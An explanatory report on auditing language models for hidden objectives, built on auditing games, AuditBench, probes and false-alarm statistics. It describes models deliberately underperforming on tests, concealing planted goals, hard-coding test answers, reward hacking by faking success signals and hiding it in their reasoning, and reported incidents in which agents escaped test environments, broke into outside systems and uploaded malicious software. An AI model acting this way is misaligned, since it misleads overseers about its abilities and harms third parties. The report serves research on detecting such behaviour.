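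The model's behaviour also provided clues. In one technique, researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Training had taught the assistant not to reveal the biases, but the messages it wrote as the user sometimes did. In another, the model continued a text that described the assistant's odd behaviour from the outside. In the original model, 1.2% of samples from the first technique and 11.4% from the second revealed information about the biases. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples with the first technique, or 25 with the second, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did.

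Both techniques almost always failed on the replication, in 100 runs each. Chance could explain the first technique's result, since a technique that works 1.2% of the time has about a 30% chance of failing in all 100 runs, but it does not plausibly explain the second's. Two models with the same planted objective can therefore differ greatly in how easily a given method exposes that objective, so a method's sensitivity on one model may be a poor guide to its sensitivity on another.

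### How much access an auditor needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and jointly varied how much of the target model each one could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate whether a classifier treats two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who reports the model's answer to a different question than the one asked.

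The third task, detecting lies in four language models, is the closest to the search for a hidden objective. Access to the last hidden layer mattered most. Access to more layers added little, and it did not always help when the auditor faced kinds of lies it had not trained on. These results come from one family of auditing methods, and others might make better use of the same access. The study also counts queries to the model as "data", so it does not establish how much the training data contributed in the game.

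Outside investigators often get less access than the successful teams had. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also could not query the main model involved, which in that respect gave them less access than the team that failed in the game.

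### Why an audit needs clean models

Every team in the first game investigated a model that had a hidden objective. The teams had to name the objective, so they were unlikely to succeed by guessing, but the game did not test whether they would correctly report that an ordinary model had none.

To test both verdicts, researchers need some models with the property and some without it. Suppose auditors examine ten of each, with these results:

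| | Auditors report the property | Auditors report nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Property planted (10 models) | 8 | 2 |
| Clean (10 models) | 3 | 7 |

The top row gives a sensitivity of 80%, and the bottom row gives a false alarm rate of 30%. By Bayes's rule, a null result multiplies the odds that a model has the property by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If the probability was 10% beforehand, it falls to about 3%.

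A game without clean models supplies only the top row, the results for models with the property. Auditors who reported the property in every model would have a perfect top row but would never clear a model. If the auditors had also reported the property in eight of the ten clean models, their sensitivity would still be 80%, but a null result would be equally likely with or without the property, so the probability that a model has it would stay at 10%.

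A simple way to audit a model is to ask it about itself. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and a fine-tuned model with a known hidden objective the same 22 yes-or-no questions. Both models answered yes when asked whether they had a hidden objective, so without the ordinary model as a control, the fine-tuned model's answer would have looked like a successful detection. The ordinary model falsely confessed on at least four of the questions. When asked about a "secret" objective instead, both models answered no, so neither wording distinguishes them.

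### Models that underperform on purpose

The second game included clean models. It concerned sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during testing. Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a model that underperforms in these tests could lead to the wrong decision.

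*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless a secret cue was present, and the red team tried to hide this. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on a set of computer security challenges. The cue let the red team prove that the ability was still there, because each of these two models had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the cue on at least one task.

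The other three models were benign. To test for false alarms, the red team gave two of them harmless oddities. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look larger than it was. For comparison, the blue team also had the original small Llama, which it knew to be benign.

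For each model, the blue team gave a probability that it was sandbagging. To win, the team had to give at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to all three benign models, with understandable evidence for each accusation. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them.

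| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one kind of task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. In its first report, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. The team's probabilities likely overstate its confidence, since the rules rewarded extreme answers, but its verdicts were mostly wrong.

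In the second phase, the team caught one of two sandbaggers and falsely accused two of three benign models. Taken at face value, those rates mean that a null result multiplied the odds that a model was a sandbagger by (1/2)/(1/3), or 1.5. The probability rose from 2/5 before the audit to 1/2 after the team cleared a model. Five models are far too few to show that such audits do harm in general, but this example shows how frequent false alarms can make an audit's null results worthless.

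### Black-box tests and probes

The blue team relied mostly on black-box methods in the first phase, and these misled it. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but a great deal in the benign models. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts thought that a score of 49.9% was suspiciously close to half and might have been calibrated to avoid attention. The team suspected Yew partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed, although Yew was the same model as the trusted reference except for its useless layers. Taylor and colleagues think these mistakes came partly from the team's assumption that the models under investigation would be more capable than the reference.

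The team also tried many prompts, looking for one that would bring out a hidden ability. Some benign models improved as much as the sandbaggers, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task. Different models responded to different prompts, so the team could not use the reference model to judge how much improvement was normal.

Probes did better. The team trained them to tell apart a model's activations when it was playing an honest character and a dishonest one. On Cedar, the probes indicated deception strongly across many tasks, and more consistently than on any other model. But the blue team did not trust them enough to act on this result. Double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, which the team noticed but could not correct for. Maple's readings looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with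 a larger, more varied set.

The probe for Oak's final layer failed altogether. The team discovered this when it instructed Oak to underperform and the probe's score did not rise. This check stopped the team from treating a low score as evidence that Oak was honest.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues examined both sandbaggers with SAEs. Some of the most active features had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have seemed suspicious. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the ordinary Llama 3.3 had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor who saw that feature could easily have accused a clean model.

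### Further training and its false alarms

In the second phase, the blue team took each model it tested, trained it on a single correct solution to a task, and measured how much its score on that task improved. The team reasoned that one example should teach a benign model very little but could release an ability that a sandbagger already had. Cedar improved sharply, especially on the tasks where it had been holding back most, and the team raised its probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

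Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team kept accusing it. The trusted reference model also gained ten points on part of a reasoning test. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. A benign model may unintentionally perform below its ability, and a rise in its score then looks the same as when a model stops underperforming on purpose.

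The team ran out of time before training any model on the computer security challenges. It trained Oak on two other tasks and saw no improvement on the challenges. The team had suspected Oak in the first phase, but it now lowered its estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging to 49% and classified the model as benign. Later analysis showed that training on one example from the challenges would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. The null result was accurate for the training the team tried, but that training could not reveal sandbagging on a task it did not cover.

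Training on the right task brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers every time. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train a model on the tasks in a test before relying on its score. The developer then needs to know only that the score reflects what the model can do, not whether the model was holding back before. But they warn that models which sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to correct than these, and some open-ended work has no correct solution to train on.

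### Choosing the false alarm rate

With enough clean examples, researchers can choose an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and then measure how much a detector still catches. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this for eight models that had planted goals and denied having them. For the typical model, three detectors ranked a lie above an honest answer in 91% to 94% of pairs. But when set to raise false alarms on no more than 2% of honest answers, they caught only 39% to 43% of the lies. If a denial has a 10% chance of being a lie and the best of these detectors raises no alarm, the chance falls only to about 6%.

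The probe's threshold must also be set correctly. The probes in the sandbagging game followed a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated that work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probes caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

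*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) sets its threshold on a larger set of controls. It checks whether a model's pattern of answers on a test fits the patterns of 171 genuine models, and flags the worst-fitting 10%. At that threshold, it flagged 28 of 31 runs in which a model sandbagged on targeted questions, but only 11 of 31 in which it sandbagged uniformly, presumably because uniform underperformance looks much like the performance of a weaker model. With a 10% false alarm rate, an auditor who checked five clean models would have a 41% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

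### Choosing the clean models

A false alarm rate applies only to benign models like those in the test. Before the main sandbagging game, the same institute ran a trial game with simpler sandbaggers and with benign models that had no planted oddities. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, was moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three benign models. In the main game, the red team chose benign models that would cause confusion, so the false alarm rate in that game is probably higher than auditors would see with ordinary benign models.

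*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) used controls matched as closely as possible. The red team trained two similar models, one on harmless data and the other on data that included a hidden harmful behaviour, and the blue team had to pick the compromised one. This tests whether auditors can tell such models apart. But the auditors know that exactly one of the pair is compromised, so they never have to decide whether a single model is clean, as a developer must before releasing it.

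In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on two benign models and three that sabotaged work for Anthropic, for instance by deleting data. The three saboteurs had not been trained to conceal this from auditors. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to study the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by flipping a coin for each model.

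The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs, but could say only that it was below 50% for the benign models. The benign models had some real faults, and one had given a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor. Both behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and Treutlein and colleagues note that the saboteurs would have been trivial to pick out if the benign models had behaved as well as the released ones. Clean controls therefore need to resemble the planted models in everything except the planted property, because otherwise the game will overstate how well the audit works.

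The AI agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its summary. In its notes on individual transcripts, the agent had almost always flagged sabotage by the other two, but it left this evidence out when it combined thousands of transcripts into a report. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

### What a few models can establish

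A single model is enough to prove that a method can succeed or fail. The first game proved that auditors with weights and training data can find a planted objective, and Cedar proved that a skilled team with 160 person-hours to examine five models can mistakenly clear a sandbagger. Neither game gives much evidence of how often auditors succeed or fail. When auditors catch one of two sandbaggers, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity runs from about 1% to 99%. The blue team's poor result in the first phase could be bad luck, since someone guessing at random would get one model or none right 19% of the time.

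Taylor and colleagues used ten models across the two games and only one blue team at a time, so they give no detection rates and describe the exercise as useful for finding ways that methods fail. Marks was more confident after the first game, and told VentureBeat that Anthropic could probably catch a hidden objective in every current model that had one. That game tested one model with one planted objective, which is too little evidence for such a broad claim. To show with 95% confidence that an audit detects at least 99% of models with planted properties, auditors would have to test about 300 such models without missing any, and the result would apply only to properties like those planted.

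Real hidden properties may be easier or harder to detect than planted ones. The red team directly trained Cedar and Oak to underperform, so neither model had to reason about when to do so. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that had to work this out might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, or might adapt to resist the auditors. Cedar and Oak also came from the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers.

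A planted model's denial may also be only a conditioned response rather than a lie, in which case a lie detector is correct not to flag it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of planted models and found limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs their makers assume. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief before the answer denies it. Detectors that use activations or output probabilities scored 50% to 65% on these models, where 50% is chance, and 81% to 85% on ordinary models instructed to lie.

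An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models that reveal their beliefs in their reasoning. Some bias of this kind is hard to avoid, because researchers can verify that a model secretly believes something only if they have a method that detects the belief in at least some situation. The tests can therefore include only lies that someone already knows how to expose.

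Auditing games are also hard to repeat with people, because there are few expert auditors and each knows the answer after playing once. AI auditors can start afresh on every run. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent found the objective from the first game in 13% of runs, and that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to its success. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. If runs were independent, four would be enough to find the objective at least once 43% of the time, so either the runs tend to fail for the same reasons or correct findings get lost when they are combined. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the results. Repeated runs can measure precisely how often an agent finds this one objective, but measuring how well it finds others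 requires more models with planted objectives.

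## AuditBench: miss rates on 56 models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted behaviours in 56 models through training and had an AI agent audit each model many times. All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user or becoming far more excitable as a conversation goes on, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. One is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another is slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

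The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed to their planted behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore used an automated questioner to extract confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and had another model rewrite the answers without the admissions. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with KTO, a method that also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The KTO models confessed less. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting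 them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

### The automated investigator

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate AI judge counts the run as a success if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 runs per set. One set contained only chat, and each of the others added one tool to chat.

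Three of the tools change how the agent samples text from the target. One has the target write the user's next message, and another has it continue raw text. Both come from the first auditing game. The third lets the agent choose the first words of the target's reply. Each tool also came in an assisted version, in which a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

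| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text continuation, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, assisted | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Petri is an open-source program from Anthropic that puts a model through many test scenarios and scores its behaviour. The agent could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations and the full transcripts. Honesty steering changes the target's activations by adding a direction computed from the difference between honest and deceptive answers. The agent performed worse with either tool than with chat alone.

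The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. The five white-box tools, which do, were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens (which translates activations from a late layer directly into words) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models trained on documents and then to imitate the rewritten answers, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

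The last three tools showed the agent activations from 50 general questions about the model. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of foreign policy may leave little trace in those activations, so the tools' poor results could partly reflect the researchers' choice of questions.

How the models were trained mattered even more for the best tool, assisted text continuation, which succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the other two groups. The overall rate therefore depends on the decision to train half of the models on documents. A likely reason for the difference is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when asked to continue a text. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, the average success rate across all the tools was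 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One of the three causes they describe is that the agent sometimes neglected the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text continuation, the agent never tried it, which explains much of the benefit of having a second model do the work.

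The tools sometimes distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained in, and the agent investigated these false leads. With the Petri summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as without them. It identified the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60.

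The third cause is that recognising evidence is easier than thinking of the hypothesis it supports. One planted behaviour is hard-coding test answers to fake solutions to impossible programming problems. The sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, the agent did make the connection. On one model biased against AI regulation, it succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14.

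The sensitivity of an audit therefore depends on both the tool and the person or system interpreting its output. If a tool produces useful evidence for 80% of hidden behaviours and the investigator interprets it correctly for half of those, the audit catches 40%. Developers who evaluate a tool's output using a judge who already knows the hidden behaviour measure only how often the tool produces useful evidence.

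The success rates apply to one pairing of investigator and target. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to narrow the gap. Agents have improved a great deal since Haiku 4.5, so an audit of the same 56 models today would probably find more of the planted behaviours. But the models developers now want to clear of dangerous properties are also far more capable than Llama 3.3, and may be better at hiding them.

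### Earlier agents and later tools

Before AuditBench, Anthropic had tested its auditing agents on fewer models. Besides the agent that investigated the reward-model objective, Anthropic built one in 2025 that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. This agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, roughly 35% to 93%.

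In a later paper, *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained one small set of extra weights that makes any of these copies state its behaviour when asked. When they added the same weights to the AuditBench models, which were not used in that training, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. AuditBench's own figure for its best tool is now 58.0%, so the improvement may be very small.

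*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two methods for finding what fine-tuning changed in a model. One keeps only the dominant direction of change in each weight matrix. This method greatly improved on earlier results for models trained on documents, but did little better than the baseline on models trained on conversations.

### From a success rate to a null result

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and an audit with a sensitivity of 58.0% finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability falls to about 4.5% by Bayes's rule. It falls only to about 6.7% with chat alone, which has a sensitivity of 35.5%, and to about 1.5% with the 86.6% sensitivity that the best tool achieved on its easiest group of models.

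These figures are only illustrative, because AuditBench contains no null results. The agent ends every run with ten guesses, whether or not it has found anything, and would do the same on a model with no planted behaviour. A run counts as a success even if the right answer is eighth on the list, but a developer reading that list would not know which guess to believe.

An auditor has to check the agent's guesses before reaching a verdict, and many are easy to check. If the agent suspects that a model hard-codes answers, the auditor can give the model impossible programming problems and see what it does. The audit's sensitivity would then be 58.0% minus the share of models for which the checks wrongly rejected a correct guess. Its false alarm rate would be the share of clean models for which at least one guess passed the checks. If that share were 30%, a null result would leave a probability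 of 6.3% instead of 4.5%.

AuditBench does not measure the false-alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. False alarms would also be hard to define, because the researchers did not remove the quirks Llama already had. The judge may therefore mark a guess wrong even when it correctly describes the model.

Shenoy and colleagues do give some information about false alarms, reporting that their adapter often attributes behaviours from its training examples to models that lack them. On the two sandbagging models from the UK institute's auditing game, 33.0% of the adapter's answers mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models that do not sandbag. One answer that does not mention sandbagging therefore multiplies the odds of sandbagging by 0.67/0.84, or about 0.8, which lowers a 10% prior only to about 8%. Comparing the rates over many answers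 would be more informative, provided the auditor knew what rate to expect from a clean model.

Repeating the audit helps only if the misses vary from run to run, and here they depend partly on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent almost always found the animal welfare behaviour but rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff. When the agent instead had a model with this favouritism write the user's messages, with assistance, the users it invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The success rate with this tool rose to 15 of 16 runs.

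Each average rate comes from 896 runs but only 14 behaviours, which also limits what it can show. If success rates for individual behaviours have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average has a standard error of about 8 points as an estimate for similar behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have slightly inflated the results.

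### Fault seeding

Software engineers have long used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method, called fault seeding, in 1972. Suppose engineers plant 20 faults in a program and testers, who don't know where they are, find 12 of them along with six real faults. The testers have found 60% of the planted faults. If they have also found 60% of the real ones, the program had 6/0.6 = 10 real faults, and four remain.

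Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, states that this calculation assumes the planted faults are representative of the native ones. If native faults were half as easy to find as planted ones, the testers would have found only 30% of them. The program would then have started with 20 native faults, and 14 would remain.

The simple ratio is no use when testers find no native faults, because it gives zero whether they found 19 of the 20 planted faults or only one. A better method is to calculate how likely testers would be to find every planted fault first if a native fault existed. If a program contains 19 planted faults and one native fault, and each is equally likely to be found last, the chance that the native fault comes last is one in 20. So if testers find all 19 planted faults before any native one, they can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that a native fault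 exists. This conclusion also depends on the faults being equally easy to find.

The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) gives two hypotheses that might lead engineers to accept that assumption. The first is that competent programmers write programs that differ from correct ones only by small changes. Planted faults are usually small changes too, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The second is that tests that catch simple faults also catch more complex ones. The counterpart for AI audits would be that a search able to find hidden flattery could also find a hidden plan, which is much harder to believe.

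Experiments on software suggest that planted and native errors both vary widely in how hard they are to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes 17 Pascal programs that different people wrote to do the same job. Researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They could plant errors that were extremely hard to find, but could not make them all equally hard. The programs' native errors also ranged from easy to very hard. Planted errors therefore need not be easier to find than native ones, and the average difficulty of an arbitrary mixture of planted errors may misrepresent that of native errors.

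Mills planted faults in the program he wanted to test. AuditBench planted behaviours in Llama, so a developer who applies its miss rates to another model must assume that they carry over. Planting behaviours in copies of the model under audit would remove that assumption, but the developer would still have to assume that planted behaviours are as hard to find as any the model already has.

### Traces left by the planting

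Fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic can leave traces that make the planted behaviour easier to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random passages of web text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the averaged differences often revealed its subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, they could be decoded into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added one of these averaged differences to the model's activations, it answered a request for a joke with a cake recipe.

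An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no traces.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can predict them better by representing cakes whatever the input. Consistent with this, cancelling the average difference made the three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and made two of them better at predicting other text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces, even when it made up only one eleventh of the data, though in some models it also weakened the planted beliefs.

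This could help explain why AuditBench models trained on documents are easier to audit than those trained on conversations, since half of the conversations were ordinary ones. But a later experiment casts doubt on mixing as a general remedy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder for activation oracles to detect in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

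Other training choices greatly affected how often the oracles identified the quirks, even though the quirks were equally strong. On average, the oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly. When Szablewski and colleagues trained a fresh model of a different type on the outputs of such a model, the rate fell to 16.3%, and for the hardest group of these models it was 5.6%. At that sensitivity, and with no false alarms, a null result lowers a 10% prior only to about 9.5%. The quirks were harmless and the models had only about a billion weights, so the rates may not carry over to large models. The differences still show that a behaviour's strength does not determine how easy it is to find.

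Shenoy and colleagues tested whether the adapter could describe a behaviour that was already in the model when they trained the adapter. For two AuditBench behaviours, it produced a correct description 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. The adapter may have learned to treat a behaviour that was already present as normal. An auditor looking for a problem that arose early in a model's training would be in the same situation.

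This suggests that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, but crude training can also make them harder to find by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens tended to reveal the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. They also retrained 80 models from another collection by a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most. Some published failures of interpretability tools may therefore be due to damaged test models.

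Wang and colleagues list AuditBench among the projects that report only how strongly their models show the planted behaviour. The current version of the AuditBench paper also mentions checks for unintended behaviours and for a loss of ability to follow instructions. These checks can identify damaged models, but they can't show that an undamaged model stores its behaviour the way a naturally misaligned model would.

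### Misalignment that nobody planted

Misalignment can also arise as a side effect of training. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests. This cheating is called reward hacking because the model earns its reward without doing the task. One method was to end a program with a success signal before the coding tests could run. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the result with four open-weight models at the UK's AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

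Many of their models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour varied between tests and training runs. One of the most misaligned, a version of the 7-billion-weight Olmo model, misbehaved in 65% of trials of a test about framing a colleague, but in 2.5% to 5.5% of trials of three other tests. A second training run from a different random start gave 39% on the first test. An auditor who used only the other three tests would have seen much less misbehaviour.

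Golechha and colleagues also found that a training penalty affected what a model revealed. When they penalised the model for straying from its original behaviour, it still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. An auditor who relied on that reasoning would be more likely to miss the cheating. A benchmark of planted behaviours would reveal this effect only if its makers varied the penalty.

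These models also involved some planting. In some runs, the researchers trained them on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the cheats, and this alone made two of the four models more misaligned before they had cheated. But nobody trained them to frame colleagues, so they are closer to natural cases than the AuditBench models are. Like the models used to test lie detectors, though, they can include only misalignment that some test has already exposed.

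In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues reported that Anthropic's pre-release audit had caught all three planted saboteurs. Later that year, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python packages and explained away strong evidence that the library was real. Anthropic's pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment this severe.

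The two results are compatible because the planted saboteurs were deliberately working against Anthropic, while the models in the incidents were recklessly pursuing an assigned task. Anthropic had seen milder forms of this recklessness, but it had never tested models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. When it simulated one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The audit had missed this easily triggered behaviour because nobody had created the right situation, and success at detecting planted saboteurs could not have revealed that gap.

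### The case for planted tests

The main argument for planted behaviours is that without them, an auditor has to guess how sensitive a search is. *Fault-Based Testing* calls the assumptions behind fault seeding "troubling" and warns against trusting the resulting estimates much, but prefers a prediction with known weaknesses to a guess. It recommends combining estimates made in different ways.

Planted faults can also lead testers to real ones. The same chapter uses a short program that converts the line endings of text files, which one of its authors used regularly and believed to be correct. A test file with two kinds of line ending, added to catch a planted fault, made the original program fail too. In AI audits, a search developed on planted behaviours can also find natural ones. The Anthropic agent that caught seven of ten planted behaviours also found that Claude 4 tends to drift into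 expressions of spiritual bliss. This shows that such an agent can find something nobody planted, but not how often it will.

If a tool misses a planted behaviour that researchers deliberately made strong, in an otherwise undamaged model, there is little reason to trust it to find subtler ones. Comparing tools requires weaker assumptions than estimating a tool's absolute success rate, but the ranking can change with the type of model. In AuditBench, text continuation did far better than other tools on models trained on documents but had almost no advantage on the hardest group.

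Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models made in many different ways, including the second-hand models that were hardest to read with their tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also advise against relying on one type of training, because nobody knows which type best resembles a future model with a natural problem. Until someone does, a cautious auditor could use the success rate from the hardest group instead of the average. In AuditBench that rate is about 22%, so a null result would lower a 10% prior to about 8%, even with no false alarms.

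## Anthropic's argument that its 2026 models lack hidden misalignment

Developers do not know exactly how sensitive their audits are when they decide whether to release a model. Anthropic argues in a series of risk reports that its models are unlikely to have hidden misalignment serious enough to help cause a catastrophe. A model is misaligned if it has aims or behaviors that its developer did not intend.

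### From Claude Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run that assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. It judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that these models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe.

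They had only moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 lacked coherent dangerous goals, so their overall rating also had to rest on the possibility that a model with such goals would be too unreliable to achieve them, or that people would catch it trying. Two Anthropic colleagues reviewed the report, as did METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Both reviews accepted the risk level but doubted some of the arguments for it. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes, Anthropic also extended its conclusion to future models within a stated scope, so part of the claim was about models that nobody had yet examined.

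Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 based its case on three claims. The first was that dangerous misalignment was unlikely even before testing, given experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard researchers had found it to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models on purpose. The second was that the pre-release assessment had found no dangerous coherent goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. The third was that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* used the same structure.

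The third claim became harder to defend as models improved. Anthropic rated the risk from its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models. It said it would have to speed up work on mitigations to keep risks low. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic's admission that the errors reflected a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

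### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) reorganised the case into eight claims about the models that existed on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall. The claims concern eight ways a misaligned model could raise the risk of catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, copying its weights to computers outside Anthropic's control, or undermining decisions within a major government.

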